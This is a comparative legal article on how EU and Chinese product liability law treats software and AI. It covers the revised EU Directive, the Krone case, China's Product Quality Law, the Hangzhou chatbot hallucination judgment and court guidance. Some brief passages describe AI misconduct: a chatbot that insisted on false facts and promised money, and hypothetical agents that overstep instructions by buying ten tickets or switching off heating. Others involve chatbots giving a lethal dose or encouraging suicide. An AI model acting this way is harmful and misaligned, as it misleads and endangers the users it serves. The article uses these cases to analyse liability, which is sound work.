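# Chinese and EU product liability for software and for AI risks that could not be discovered

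## Product liability and the state of the reforms in December 2026

Product liability is the part of private law that decides when a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its product. It developed around manufactured goods such as cars, medicines and household appliances, and its application to software was long uncertain. If the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that companies now sell to the public count as products, an injured user may not have to show that the developer was careless. European Union (EU) legislation requires member states to treat software, including AI systems, as a product from 9 December 2026. China has not settled the question by legislation, and its statute on product quality still uses a definition of "product" from 1993. Attempts to modernise Chinese law have so far produced only an official consultation draft, some court decisions and proposals by scholars.

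### Strict liability, fault liability and what a claimant must prove

Suppose a phone charger overheats and burns its owner's hand. Under fault liability, the manufacturer pays only if it failed to take the care the law required, so the owner has to find a mistake, such as a skipped insulation test or unread complaints. If a defective unit got through every test a careful firm would run, the owner bears the loss. Under strict liability, if the owner shows that the charger was defective and that the defect caused the harm, the manufacturer pays however careful it was. The usual justification is that the manufacturer decides how much to test and can spread the cost of a rare failure over the price of every charger, while the owner can do neither.

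In October 2026, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, argued in a parliamentary debate that AI companies should be liable for the harm their models cause (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). She said that nobody calls an exploding charger innovative; people call it junk and hold the manufacturer liable. The EU had already passed such rules for physical injuries two years earlier, but they did not yet apply.

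Strict liability still requires the claimant to prove defect, damage and causation. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's commentary of June 2026, explains that the new EU rules keep this requirement from the old ones but allow courts to presume a defect or a causal link in certain cases. EU law defines a defect as a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect. Chinese law asks whether the product poses an unreasonable danger to persons or property. The charger is defective under both tests. Causation is often harder to prove, since the owner has to show that the fire began in the charger and not in the wall socket, and a fire tends to destroy the evidence.

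The new EU rules cover injury to natural persons, including psychological harm, and damage to their property. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that they also cover the loss or corruption of data. The rules drop the old 500-euro threshold for property claims, but compensation for pain and suffering still depends on national law. In China, the Product Quality Law, the general statute on product quality and defects, covers personal injury and damage to property other than the defective product. In both systems, a buyer who only wants a defective charger replaced has to rely on the contract of sale.

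The EU rules do not cover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to property. This is a large gap for AI. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf). A company that sells such an agent under its own brand will owe compensation regardless of fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. The customer must then rely on contract or on fault liability, which still exists alongside strict liability in both the EU and China.

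### Why software strains rules made for goods

Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) explains that the EU reformed its 1985 rules because they dated from a time when products were mostly physical and worked on their own. If a charger's hardware is sound but an error in the program that limits its current causes a fire, a court can treat the whole charger as the defective product. But a statute about movable things or manufactured articles does not plainly cover a program supplied separately, as an app or as a service on a distant server. Before the reform, lawyers disputed whether software was a product at all, as Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A chatbot that advises a user to mix two dangerous cleaning agents is even further from the classic case of a defective physical product, because it delivers only text.

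Software can also change after sale, but older product liability rules judge a product as it was when the manufacturer first put it on the market. A charger's program may change every month, and an update that raises the current limit half a year after the sale creates a danger that did not exist at release. Under the older rules, the manufacturer could use that fact as a defence. However, it can also remotely repair every unit it has sold, which appliance makers could not do in 1985. According to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, the German reform takes this ability into account when courts decide whether a product is defective.

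Testing a sample also reveals much less about software than about physical products. A manufacturer can expose some chargers to heat, damp and excess voltage and learn a good deal about the rest, because the same physics applies to all of them. A program with only 100 independent on/off settings has 2^100 possible configurations, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, accepts far more distinct inputs than that. It may answer the same question differently each time, and its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, which engineers cannot simply read as they would a list of rules. Tests can find dangerous behaviour in such a model but cannot show that none remains. Some of it will appear only after release, and a liability rule has to determine who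 pays for the resulting harm.

### The EU: one directive, 27 national laws

Directive 85/374/EEC of 1985 introduced strict product liability to the EU. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised Directive, replaces it. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the revised Directive dates from 23 October 2024, entered into force on 8 December 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to comply. It names software as a product and extends the manufacturer's responsibility beyond release for as long as the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through updates.

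The revised Directive's entry into force did not make any developer liable, because a directive binds the member states, which must pass national laws to give it effect (transposition). Jones Day explains that these laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the Directive unless its text expressly allows it. One permitted departure concerns the development risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not reveal the defect.

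The new rules apply only to products released after 8 December 2026. The original text set the cut-off a day later, which left out products released on 9 December. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 member states by the law firm Reed Smith, notes the official correction. An AI model released in November 2026 therefore stays under the old national rules even if it injures someone in 2028, unless a later change is large enough for the changed model to count legally as a new product. Developers replace their models often, so the old rules will lose importance sooner for them than for makers of cars or boilers.

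At least four member states have completed transposition. Hungary's parliament adopted its law on 16 December 2025, Lithuania's followed on 25 June 2026 and Croatia amended its Civil Obligations Act on 7 July. Reed Smith counted only these three in late summer. The German Bundestag then passed a new Product Liability Act on 8 October, and it was published in the federal law gazette on 27 October, as Januschewsky reports. According to the German government's bill (Deutscher Bundestag), the new Act replaces the 1989 Act because so much of it had to change.

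The true number may be higher than four. The Dutch and Slovak bills were already before parliament in late summer and heading for adoption in the autumn, and nine states besides Germany had drafts at earlier stages. But not every member state will transpose the directive by the deadline. Austria's justice ministry sent its draft to parliament only on 23 October and closed the consultation on 12 November; on 4 December Januschewsky could find no government bill on the parliament's website. Reed Smith had found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

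Under settled EU case law, an injured person cannot enforce a directive against a private company if the state has not transposed it, though a state that misses the deadline may owe compensation. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law permits. Austria's Act of 1988 defines a product as a movable physical thing, which leaves a judge little room to include a cloud service. Januschewsky, who develops software himself, still advises Austrian firms to prepare as if the new rules already applied. This seems sensible because a developer that sells across the EU will face them in Germany anyway.

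### China: statutes in force and a draft that has stalled

The Civil Code and the Product Quality Law govern product liability in China. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, sets out the basic rules in Articles 1202 to 1207. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, and the injured person may sue either the manufacturer or the seller. If a defect is discovered after release, Article 1206 requires the manufacturer and seller to stop sales, warn users or recall the product. They are liable for any additional harm if they fail to act in time. The Civil Code does not define "product" or "defect", so courts take those definitions, and the manufacturer's defences, from the Product Quality Law, which has been in force since 1993 and was last amended in 2018.

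In October 2023, China's State Administration for Market Regulation (市场监管总局) proposed a full revision of the Product Quality Law. *关于征求《中华人民共和国产品质量法（公开征求意见稿）》意见的通知* (2023) invited public comments on a draft of 111 articles within one month. The draft would give an injured person up to twenty years from the product's delivery to its first consumer to bring a claim, instead of the present ten, which would help people whose injuries appear late. On software, the draft stays close to the present law. Article 2 defines products as articles that someone has processed or made for sale, and no provision mentions software or AI. The final article leaves the commencement date blank.

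Nothing in the national legislature's timetable suggests that anyone will fill them in soon. The 2026 legislative plan of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (全国人大常委会, 2026), adopted in principle in December 2025 and amended in April 2026, lists fifteen bills for continued deliberation and nineteen for a first reading. A revision of the Product Quality Law is not among them or in the longer list of projects in preparation. The plan lets the Standing Committee add bills that carry out decisions of the Communist Party's leadership, so an unscheduled revision is possible. But a bill normally needs three readings, which makes enactment before the end of 2026 very unlikely.

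The plan mentions AI once, among subjects on which the responsible bodies should press ahead with research and drafting, for deliberation when circumstances allow. The previous year's plan also included AI legislation, but no official draft has followed, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has written a model AI law, and a group at China University of Political Science and Law has written a draft with fuller liability rules, but neither has legal force. In November 2026, the news outlet ifeng reported that China's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such legislation need not include new rules on compensation. The article on AI that China added to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, for example, committed the state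 to supporting innovation and strengthening safety supervision but set no detailed duties for companies.

In the meantime, courts must apply the existing statutes. In what Legal 500 calls China's first AI hallucination case, a dispute over false information from a chatbot, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that generative AI is a service. The judgment does not bind other Chinese courts, but it is the clearest judicial answer so far to a question the legislature has not acted on.

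The table below compares the two systems on software, undiscoverable defects and updates, and keeps Chinese law in force apart from the 2023 draft.

| | EU: revised Directive (enacted; national laws due by 9 December 2026) | China: law in force | China: 2023 draft (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | A product, whether installed on a device or supplied through the cloud; free and open-source software is exempt if its supply is not commercial | No mention in the definition of "product"; one court has treated generative AI as a service | No mention in the definition of "product" |
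| **Undiscoverable defects** | Development risk defence, which member states may exclude under certain conditions | Development risk defence, judged at release | Same defence, also judged at release |
| **Updates** | Manufacturer liable for defects that arise while it controls the product, including through faulty or missing safety updates | No specific rule; duty to act on defects found after release, with liability for the additional harm | No specific rule; similar liability for the additional harm |

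## When software and AI models are products under EU law

Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Directive, defines a product as any movable, even one that forms part of something else. The term includes electricity, raw materials, software and digital manufacturing files, such as the design file that a 3D printer turns into an object. The revised Directive does not define software. The drafters left out a definition deliberately, according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a study by seven law professors of how the new rules apply to chatbots and social media.

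The recitals, the numbered reasons that precede a directive's articles, are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the final text before signature, lists operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples of software. Under the recital, software is a product however it is supplied, so a chatbot on a remote server qualifies just as a program on a phone does. The developer, including the provider of an AI system under the EU's AI Act, counts as the manufacturer. Article 4 does not mention cloud delivery, so a court that applies the rules to a cloud service will have to rely on the recital.

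The new definition settles the old dispute about whether software is a product. The 1985 directive covered movables and electricity, and Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, describes how commentators used to argue that it covered software because the disk carrying the program was a movable. That argument didn't work for downloaded software. Some lawyers took the mention of electricity as proof that the directive excluded all other intangible things, while others took it as a sign that the directive could include them. In Wagner's view, the new definition also covers software written to order for a single customer.

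The rules cover products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free. They therefore apply to the free version of a commercial chatbot, but not to open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. An AI model that another company builds into its own product is a component, so if a carmaker installs a defective model and the car hits a pedestrian as a result, the model's developer can be liable alongside the carmaker.

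The Directive covers services only if they are "related services", meaning digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions. The European Parliament and Council give as examples live traffic data for a navigation system, a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, and a voice assistant that controls other devices. A related service counts as a component if the product's manufacturer supplies it or consents to someone else supplying it. Making a connection technically possible does not in itself count as consent. An app is now a product in its own right, so a service connected only to an app might also qualify. Wagner leaves open how far courts will take this.

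### The horseradish case

On 31 December 2016 the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* mistakenly advised readers with rheumatic pain to cover the sore area with grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader kept the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher, lost in two courts and appealed to Austria's Supreme Court, which referred a question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. 2TG's *VI v KRONE* (2021), a barristers' case note, quotes the question as whether "a physical copy of a daily newspaper" with an inaccurate health tip could be a defective product.

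The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that faulty advice about horseradish did not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), a product is defective because of its own inherent characteristics, including its presentation and use, and the advice concerned horseradish, not the newspaper. The judges treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as merely its medium, and the 1985 directive contained no liability for services. The European Commission proposed a separate law on liability for services in 1990, but it never passed. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

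The legislators kept the rule that information is not a product. Recital 13 gives as examples the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software". Wagner finds the last example puzzling, since all software runs on source code. He suggests limiting the exclusion to what the Commission's original proposal called "pure information". On that reading, a program printed in a textbook is information, but it becomes a product when it runs in a thermostat.

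### Whether a chatbot is a tool or a service

To argue that the Directive does not apply, a chatbot's developer can claim that the chatbot is a service, or accept that it is software and claim that its answers are only information.

The European Law Institute separates software from services by asking who is using the software. A person who buys a car and drives it uses a product, while a taxi passenger receives a service from a company that uses one. For software, the Institute proposes looking at who chose the program over other means, who decides when to run it, who enters the prompts or other data, and who first checks the result. Someone who asks a chatbot to find a restaurant has chosen the chatbot, but if they consult a restaurant-rating site that runs one in the background, the site's operator has chosen it.

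By these criteria, a companion chatbot that encourages a lonely user to attempt suicide is a product, and so is an app that examines a photograph of a skin cancer and tells the user not to worry. China has not enacted a comparable definition, and the Hangzhou Internet Court has called generative AI a service, not a product.

Social media is a harder case, because a platform that selects and orders posts may well be providing a service. The Institute suggests two other ways to bring it under the Directive. The first relies on *Veedfald*, a 2001 judgment in which the Court of Justice applied product liability to a defective fluid that a Danish healthcare provider had made for use in its own hospitals, even though the provider had never sold it. By analogy, a platform that developed its own ranking software could be liable as the manufacturer of that software. The second is to treat the platform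 as a related service of the app through which people reach it. The Institute is unsure about both, because the Court might consider ranking software too interwoven with the service to assess separately, and might find the argument about the app far-fetched.

The Institute also calls its test tentative, since only the Court of Justice can settle the line between software and services. That may take years, because someone must first be injured by a product released under the new rules, sue, and reach a national court willing to refer the question.

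### Information, or the output of a defective system

The best argument for treating a chatbot's answer as information is that Recital 13 has no exception for machine-written text. Wagner would exclude from the Directive both medical errors in an e-book and an app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms. False advice about mushrooms is equally dangerous in a newspaper, an e-book and a chat window, and in each case a person has to read, believe and act on it. If the e-book's publisher is not strictly liable, it seems arbitrary to treat the chatbot's developer differently. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, expected that AI companies might use *Krone* to argue this.

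The opposing argument is that the newspaper in *Krone* was a sound product, and the error came from the people who wrote and edited the article. A chatbot's wrong answer comes from the running of the software itself, so the error belongs to the product's inherent characteristics, which the Court found was not the case with the newspaper. Two passages from the European Parliament and Council support this argument. They describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and in recital 32 they hold a manufacturer liable for harmful behaviour if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

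The European Law Institute takes this second view and tests it on variations of the horseradish case. In the first, a social media platform displays a user's recipe that says eight hours instead of eight minutes because of a typing error. The recipe is information because the platform's software only displayed what someone else wrote. If the platform's AI system instead writes the recipe from several sources and arrives at eight hours, the system is defective. The Institute also considers the system defective if it wrote nothing but was trained to prefer the longest treatment time, and therefore showed only the wrong recipe when correct ones were available.

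The Institute's view is more convincing. Many AI systems, such as chatbots and diagnostic apps, deliver only information, and the express inclusion of AI systems would mean little for them if the exclusion covered all information. The legislators also accept strict liability for traffic data, which is information, when a navigation system depends on it. Wagner's mushroom app need not contradict this view. An app that displays the fixed text of a field guide resembles an e-book, while one that identifies a mushroom from a photograph resembles the skin cancer app.

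Still, no court has adopted the Institute's distinction, and several people who wrote the study had worked on the Institute's earlier proposals for the reform, so they are not neutral. The distinction will also be difficult to apply to a chatbot that searches the web and mixes quotations with its own wording in one answer. Bertuzzi points out that *Krone* concerned a finished product, and that a court could avoid the problem for models inside other products by treating the model as a related service and thus as a component.

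### A wrong dose

Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take the medicine methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. Suppose that Marta, who lives in Germany, has lost the leaflet and asks the free version of a chatbot released in January 2027 how often to take her methotrexate. The chatbot answers that she should take her dose every day. She follows the answer, and after six days she is in hospital with damaged bone marrow.

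The chatbot is software, even though it is free and runs on a distant server. Marta chose it, typed the question and was the first to read the answer, so by the Institute's criteria she was using a product. If the model composed the answer, the error lies in the system. If the chatbot merely displayed a misprinted page from a health website, the developer can rely on *Krone*, but probably not if the chatbot picked that page over several correct ones because of a flaw in how it ranks sources.

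Marta must also show a defect. A harmful answer does not prove one, because the public cannot expect absolute safety, and the European Law Institute leaves it to national courts to decide how reliable medical software has to be. However, questions about doses are an easily foreseeable use of a general chatbot. Under recital 31, a notice under the chat window saying that answers can be wrong cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Article 15 also forbids the developer from excluding its liability in the terms of use.

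Causation is less certain, because Marta took the tablets herself. The Directive does not settle when a person's own decision breaks the link between a defect and an injury, so German law would govern that question. If the pharmacy's label was clearly marked "once a week", the court could also reduce her compensation because of her own fault.

The result would change little if a start-up had built a medication app on the developer's model. Marta could sue both companies, but the developer would not be liable if it proved that the app's design, or the start-up's instructions to the developer, had caused the defect. If a pharmacist had asked the chatbot and passed on the answer, the pharmacist would have provided a service and would be liable only under other rules, such as fault liability. Marta could still sue the developer. But if the courts treat chatbot answers as information, she would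 have no claim under the Directive against anyone and would have to prove that someone was careless.

### Which losses count

Article 6 contains a closed list of damage, and a loss that falls outside it does not trigger strict liability, however serious the defect.

| | Recoverable | Not recoverable under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| **Life and health** | Death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm | Anxiety or distress below that threshold |
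| **Property** | Private property, including property with some professional use | The defective product itself; property used only for professional purposes |
| **Data** | Destruction or corruption of purely private data | Data with any professional use; leaks and unauthorised access |
| **Money and rights** | Financial losses that result from the damage above | Pure economic loss; privacy infringements and discrimination on their own |

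These rules compensate only damage suffered by natural persons, although an insurer that has paid an injured person may take over the claim. Marta could recover her medical costs and lost wages, and compensation for pain to the extent German law provides it. The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability, but Wagner notes that the revised Directive removes that option.

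Psychological harm must be serious. The legislators describe it in recital 21 as medically certified damage that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. The European Law Institute thinks this may be narrower than the usual concept of damage in some national laws, and notes that many typical harms from AI, such as manipulation and discrimination, will often fall outside the list.

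The limits for property and data differ. Article 6 covers a laptop that its owner uses for both work and leisure, but not a file on it that is used for both. Summaries tend to blur this difference. Bertuzzi, for example, applies the phrase "not used for professional purposes" to both property and data. Wagner expects few successful claims even for private files, because an owner with a backup has lost nothing and files such as wedding photographs seldom have a market price.

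The list does not cover money wasted by an AI agent. Suppose Tomás asks an agent to book one flight for 300 euros and it buys ten non-refundable tickets. He has lost 2,700 euros, but he has no injury, damaged property or missing data. His loss is purely economic, like the Institute's example of a loss from flawed investment software, so he can claim only under contract or fault liability.

Small differences in the facts change the result. If the agent turns off the heating in his house and the pipes burst, he can claim for the damage to the house. If it deletes his files, he can claim the cost of restoring family photographs but not business invoices. If it destroys the only key to his private cryptocurrency wallet, he can arguably recover the value of the coins, because that financial loss results from the destruction of private data. He cannot recover their value if the agent sends them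 to a swindler.

Tomás might also become clinically depressed over the wasted 2,700 euros. Psychological illness is on the list of harms that can be compensated, but a defect is a lack of safety, so he would have to show that people are entitled to expect a booking agent not to endanger their health in this way. If he succeeded, he would recover the cost of therapy and any lost earnings, but not the price of the tickets, because the depression did not cause that loss.

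### Industry's case against including software

Parts of the software industry opposed the extension. ITI (2022), an association of 80 technology companies, argued that strict liability suits hardware because manufacturers cannot repair it remotely and it can injure people directly. It said that software cannot do physical harm by itself and that no amount of testing will find every bug before release. It called foreseeing harm from general-purpose AI "nearly impossible". It added that people could already sue under contract or for fault, and that developers might hold back new products if the EU were the first to impose strict liability on software. BSA, a software industry association, asked legislators to exclude standalone software, especially software supplied as a service. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a study by the think tank ECIPE, warned that insurers would struggle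 to assess the new risks and that companies would find it harder to get affordable cover.

The European Parliament and Council wanted injured people to have the same protection whatever technology had harmed them. In recital 3, they also expect legal certainty to encourage the adoption of AI, whereas ITI predicted the opposite. They write in recital 17 that digital services determine a product's safety as much as physical components do, and so do not accept that software is harmless because it is intangible. A bug makes software defective only if it leaves the product less safe than people are entitled to expect, which weakens the objection that bugs are inevitable.

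The ability to repair software remotely may actually be a reason for strict liability. Wagner argues that liability should follow control over a risk, and a developer who can change every copy of a program after sale has that control. The insurance objection is harder to dismiss, because a developer can spread the cost of accidents over its prices only if insurers can estimate how often a general-purpose model will injure someone.

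Industry won a concession on data. The Commission's draft had covered data with mixed private and professional use, and the final text does not. But software stayed in the directive, and the Parliament adopted its position in March 2024 by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, according to Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products*. Wagner writes that commercial interests did not oppose the directive, which the papers from ITI and BSA contradict. He is right that resistance was much weaker than in the 1970s and 1980s, when industry fought the first directive for almost ten years. One explanation he offers is that many consumer goods now come from China and other countries outside the EU, so European industry associations had little reason to defend the manufacturers.

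## When software and AI models are products under Chinese law

China's Product Quality Law defines a product as a "product" (产品) processed or made for sale, which is circular. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at King & Wood, translates the quoted word as "goods". The definition mentions neither software nor electricity, so Chinese lawyers cannot use the argument some European lawyers made under the 1985 directive, that other intangible things are products because electricity is one.

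The 2023 draft keeps the definition almost word for word but removes the circularity by replacing the second 产品 with 物品, which normally means a physical article. If enacted, this wording would make it harder to argue that a downloaded program is a product. The market regulator left out software even though the draft includes rules for online sellers and e-commerce platforms, and a "sandbox" for trying out new products under supervision.

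The words "for sale" may also exclude chatbots that many people use for free. EU law covers free products if a company supplies them commercially. Article 91 of China's 2023 draft would make manufacturers responsible for gifts and prizes, but a free app is not clearly either one. A court could still decide that a free version is "for sale" because the company offers it to sell subscriptions.

### Devices, separate programs and online services

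Software built into a device is the easiest case, because a court can treat the whole device as the defective product, as with the phone charger. The injured person can then sue the device's manufacturer without finding out who wrote the program.

Software that a customer buys separately is harder to classify. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a program to control his laser cutter, and a bug leaves the laser on and starts a fire. A company made and sold the program, which fits the definition in force, but it delivered no physical object. No Chinese statute settles whether the hobbyist can rely on strict liability, whereas EU law treats the program as a product.

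The user of an online AI system does not receive a copy of the model. The company runs the model on its own servers and sends back answers, which looks more like a service than a product. In its hallucination case, the Hangzhou Internet Court concluded that the AI system was a service.

### The Hangzhou judgment

The court published an account of the case on its WeChat channel on 29 December 2025. It had not released the judgment by February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) describes the case in detail and includes a comment by Xiao Wan, head of the court's cross-border trade division.

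On 29 June 2025, a Mr Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college, and it gave him false information about one of the college's campuses. When he objected, it still said that the campus existed and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. When he showed it the college's official admissions information, it said it had made a mistake and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did so in July, asking for 9,999 yuan.

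The court first held that the chatbot's promise of money was not binding. Under Chinese law, an AI system is not a person and cannot make a binding declaration. The company had not used the chatbot to express its own intention, and users could not reasonably rely on a promise that a model had generated at random.

Liang also argued that the false information had misled him. The court had to decide whether the company was strictly liable for it or liable only if it was at fault. It chose fault liability under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, because the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which Chinese regulators issued in 2023, treat generative AI as a service. It added four reasons:

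- A general chatbot has no specific purpose, and there are no workable standards for inspecting its quality.
- The information it generates is not normally "highly dangerous" in the sense of the Civil Code.
- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the chatbot writes.
- Strict liability could burden providers too heavily and hold back the AI industry.

The court then set out three duties of care. A provider must strictly screen out toxic, harmful and illegal content. It must prominently warn users that answers may be wrong, and warn them explicitly at the right moment if a question affects someone's safety or other major interests. It must also use the technical measures common in the industry to make its system about as reliable as the market average. CTILS adds that the court demanded more of services for health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

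Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in 浙江法治报 that these duties differ in strictness. A provider is at fault whenever its system generates illegal content, but for ordinary inaccuracies a court considers only whether the provider took reasonable measures.

The company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. The court found that the company was not at fault, that Liang had not proved any loss, and that the false information had not materially affected his decision about where to apply. It dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

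### How well the reasons hold up

Liang would probably have lost under strict liability too. He claimed for a missed chance to apply and for the cost of checking the facts and suing. These are pure economic losses, and he did not prove them. The EU rules would not have compensated him either. The court could therefore have dismissed the claim without deciding whether a chatbot is a product, and a later court has good grounds to reconsider that question in a case with a real injury.

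The regulators' use of the word "service" is weak evidence that a chatbot is not a product. They can call operating a chatbot a service without deciding how the Product Quality Law, a higher-ranking statute, applies to injuries. A bottle of soy sauce on a restaurant table is still a product, even though the restaurant provides a service.

The lack of inspection standards is not decisive either, because the law also covers products that have no standard. As Chambers explains, a product is defective if it breaches a national or industry safety standard or, where none exists, if it is unreasonably dangerous. The lack of a specific purpose is a better argument, since it is hard to decide how safe a system should be if people use it for poems, homework and medical questions. But that argument does not help a company that markets its chatbot for one purpose, such as checking medicines.

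The court's remark about high danger concerns a different kind of strict liability, which falls under the Civil Code's special rules for highly dangerous activities such as handling explosives. Product liability does not require unusual danger. For example, a phone charger's manufacturer is strictly liable when the charger overheats, even though chargers are normally harmless.

The court's most serious argument is that developers have limited foresight and control over a chatbot's answers. Xiao Wan writes that a conventional product has fixed functions and risks, while a chatbot responds to open-ended instructions and never produces exactly the same output twice. A developer cannot know which user will receive which wrong answer, but strict liability applies to the charger's manufacturer even though it cannot know which charger will fail. Both can measure how often failures happen. A later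 Xinhua report in 浙江法治报 (2026) mentions tests by a Tsinghua team, published in February 2025, in which several popular models had hallucination rates above 19 percent. A developer also keeps control after release through its updates.

The claim that strict liability would hold back the industry is a prediction, and EU legislators were not persuaded when software companies made the same one. Xiao Wan makes a more specific argument for fault liability, that courts can raise the standard of care as the technology improves. That is an advantage, but if the standard is based on common industry practice and every developer leaves out an expensive safeguard, a court may find that none of them was careless.

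The reasons justify fault liability for a general chatbot's harmless mistakes much better than they justify it for all generative AI.

### From one judgment to national guidance

Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier judgments the way English or American courts do. Chambers notes that judges may still take guidance from them, especially those of higher courts, and should follow the "Guiding Cases" that the Supreme People's Court designates. A first-instance judgment that nobody appealed would normally carry little weight.

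However, the Supreme People's Court has given the Hangzhou ruling some support. In its March 2026 work report to the national legislature, it cited a case in which a generative AI error was not an infringement because the developer had been diligent and had caused no actual harm. Dang (2026), in *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care without stifling*, notes that the report did not name the case, but the description fits the Hangzhou case. The report also praised the courts for leaving a "margin for error" in innovation.

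On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court went further and published 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026) ("the Opinions"). Under Article 3, courts must apply fault liability unless a statute clearly provides for strict liability or for presumed fault, where the defendant must prove it was careful. The Opinions are a policy document and not a formal judicial interpretation, so courts cannot cite them as the legal basis of a judgment, but lower courts are likely to follow them.

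Article 3 does not settle what counts as a product, because the Product Quality Law is one of the statutes that provide for strict liability. The Opinions deal with AI products in a separate provision. Sun Haoliang (2026), a vice-president of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *规则转译* that AI products with a physical carrier, such as self-driving cars, come under product liability because they directly affect the safety of people and property. Sun contrasts them with generative AI, which mainly outputs digital information and does not directly cause physical injury.

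Chatbot companies can still be liable under a fault standard. When a chatbot defames someone or violates their privacy, Article 7 makes the provider liable if it fails to take the necessary measures, such as stopping the output, after the victim notifies it. 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the Supreme People's Court's newspaper on how the Opinions came about, mentions another hallucination case, in which the provider was held responsible for a criminal accusation that its AI had invented. It also reports that the court's judicial committee would not rule out holding a provider liable for ignoring an obvious infringement, even if nobody had notified it.

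### When an AI agent causes physical harm

Lawyers whom Xinhua interviewed for 浙江法治报 called the Hangzhou case special because Liang had suffered no clear injury or loss of property and had used a general chatbot rather than, say, a robot with AI software. CTILS likewise treats as an open question what a provider must do if hallucinations lead to mental harm or death, especially among children, the elderly and other vulnerable users.

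Suppose the owner of a flat in Harbin connects an online AI agent to his boiler. In January the agent turns off the heating to save money, and the pipes burst. Most of the court's reasons do not apply here. The agent's output is a command that a machine carries out, so it makes little sense to call it mere information. The provider decides which devices the agent may control and could require the owner to confirm risky commands. The provider could also test whether the agent leaves the heating on in freezing weather.

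If the boiler's manufacturer had built the agent into the boiler, the owner could sue the manufacturer under strict liability, because the boiler is a physical product. But if another company supplied the agent, the boiler worked properly and only carried out a command. The agent has no physical carrier of its own, so on Sun's reading of the Opinions a court might apply fault liability. Sun explains that generative AI is treated differently because it does not directly cause physical injury, but that reason is much less convincing for an agent that operates machines. A court could therefore treat the agent as a product without contradicting the main reasons in the Hangzhou judgment, but it would have to extend a definition written for goods.

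A chatbot that recommends a fatal dose of medicine is closer to the Hangzhou case, because a person reads the answer and acts on it. A Chinese patient in Marta's position would probably have to prove fault. She could argue that a general notice in the chat window was not enough because the court requires explicit warnings for questions about personal safety. If the provider had given such a warning and used the usual safeguards, she might receive no compensation. But in Germany, a warning would not excuse an otherwise defective chatbot.

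Distinguishing software by its physical carrier can also produce odd results. Suppose a company puts the same model into a care robot and a phone app, and both give users the same wrong instruction to take a weekly medicine every day. The robot's user has a reasonable argument for strict liability, while the app's user has hardly any.

### The debate among Chinese scholars

Zheng Zhifeng, of the Southwest University of Political Science and Law, rejects the physical test in *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024), arguing that an AI product need not be tangible and that even the information a system produces can be a product. Zheng would separate products from services by type of AI system and let courts presume causation in some cases. These changes would bring Chinese law close to the EU's and remove the difference between the care robot and the phone app.

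Zheng also wants the legislature to work on an AI law and the revision of the Product Quality Law at the same time, so that their rules match. The legislature has scheduled neither, though the two drafts of an AI law written by scholars could influence its work.

Other scholars prefer to develop fault liability. Xue Jun of Peking University told Xinhua that making developers responsible for the accuracy of everything their models generate would be neither realistic nor reasonable, though they must still warn users of the risks. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, takes a middle position on false personal information generated by AI. Zhu would presume fault if the defendant processes personal information, so the defendant would have to prove that it took proper care. In other cases, the victim would have to prove fault.

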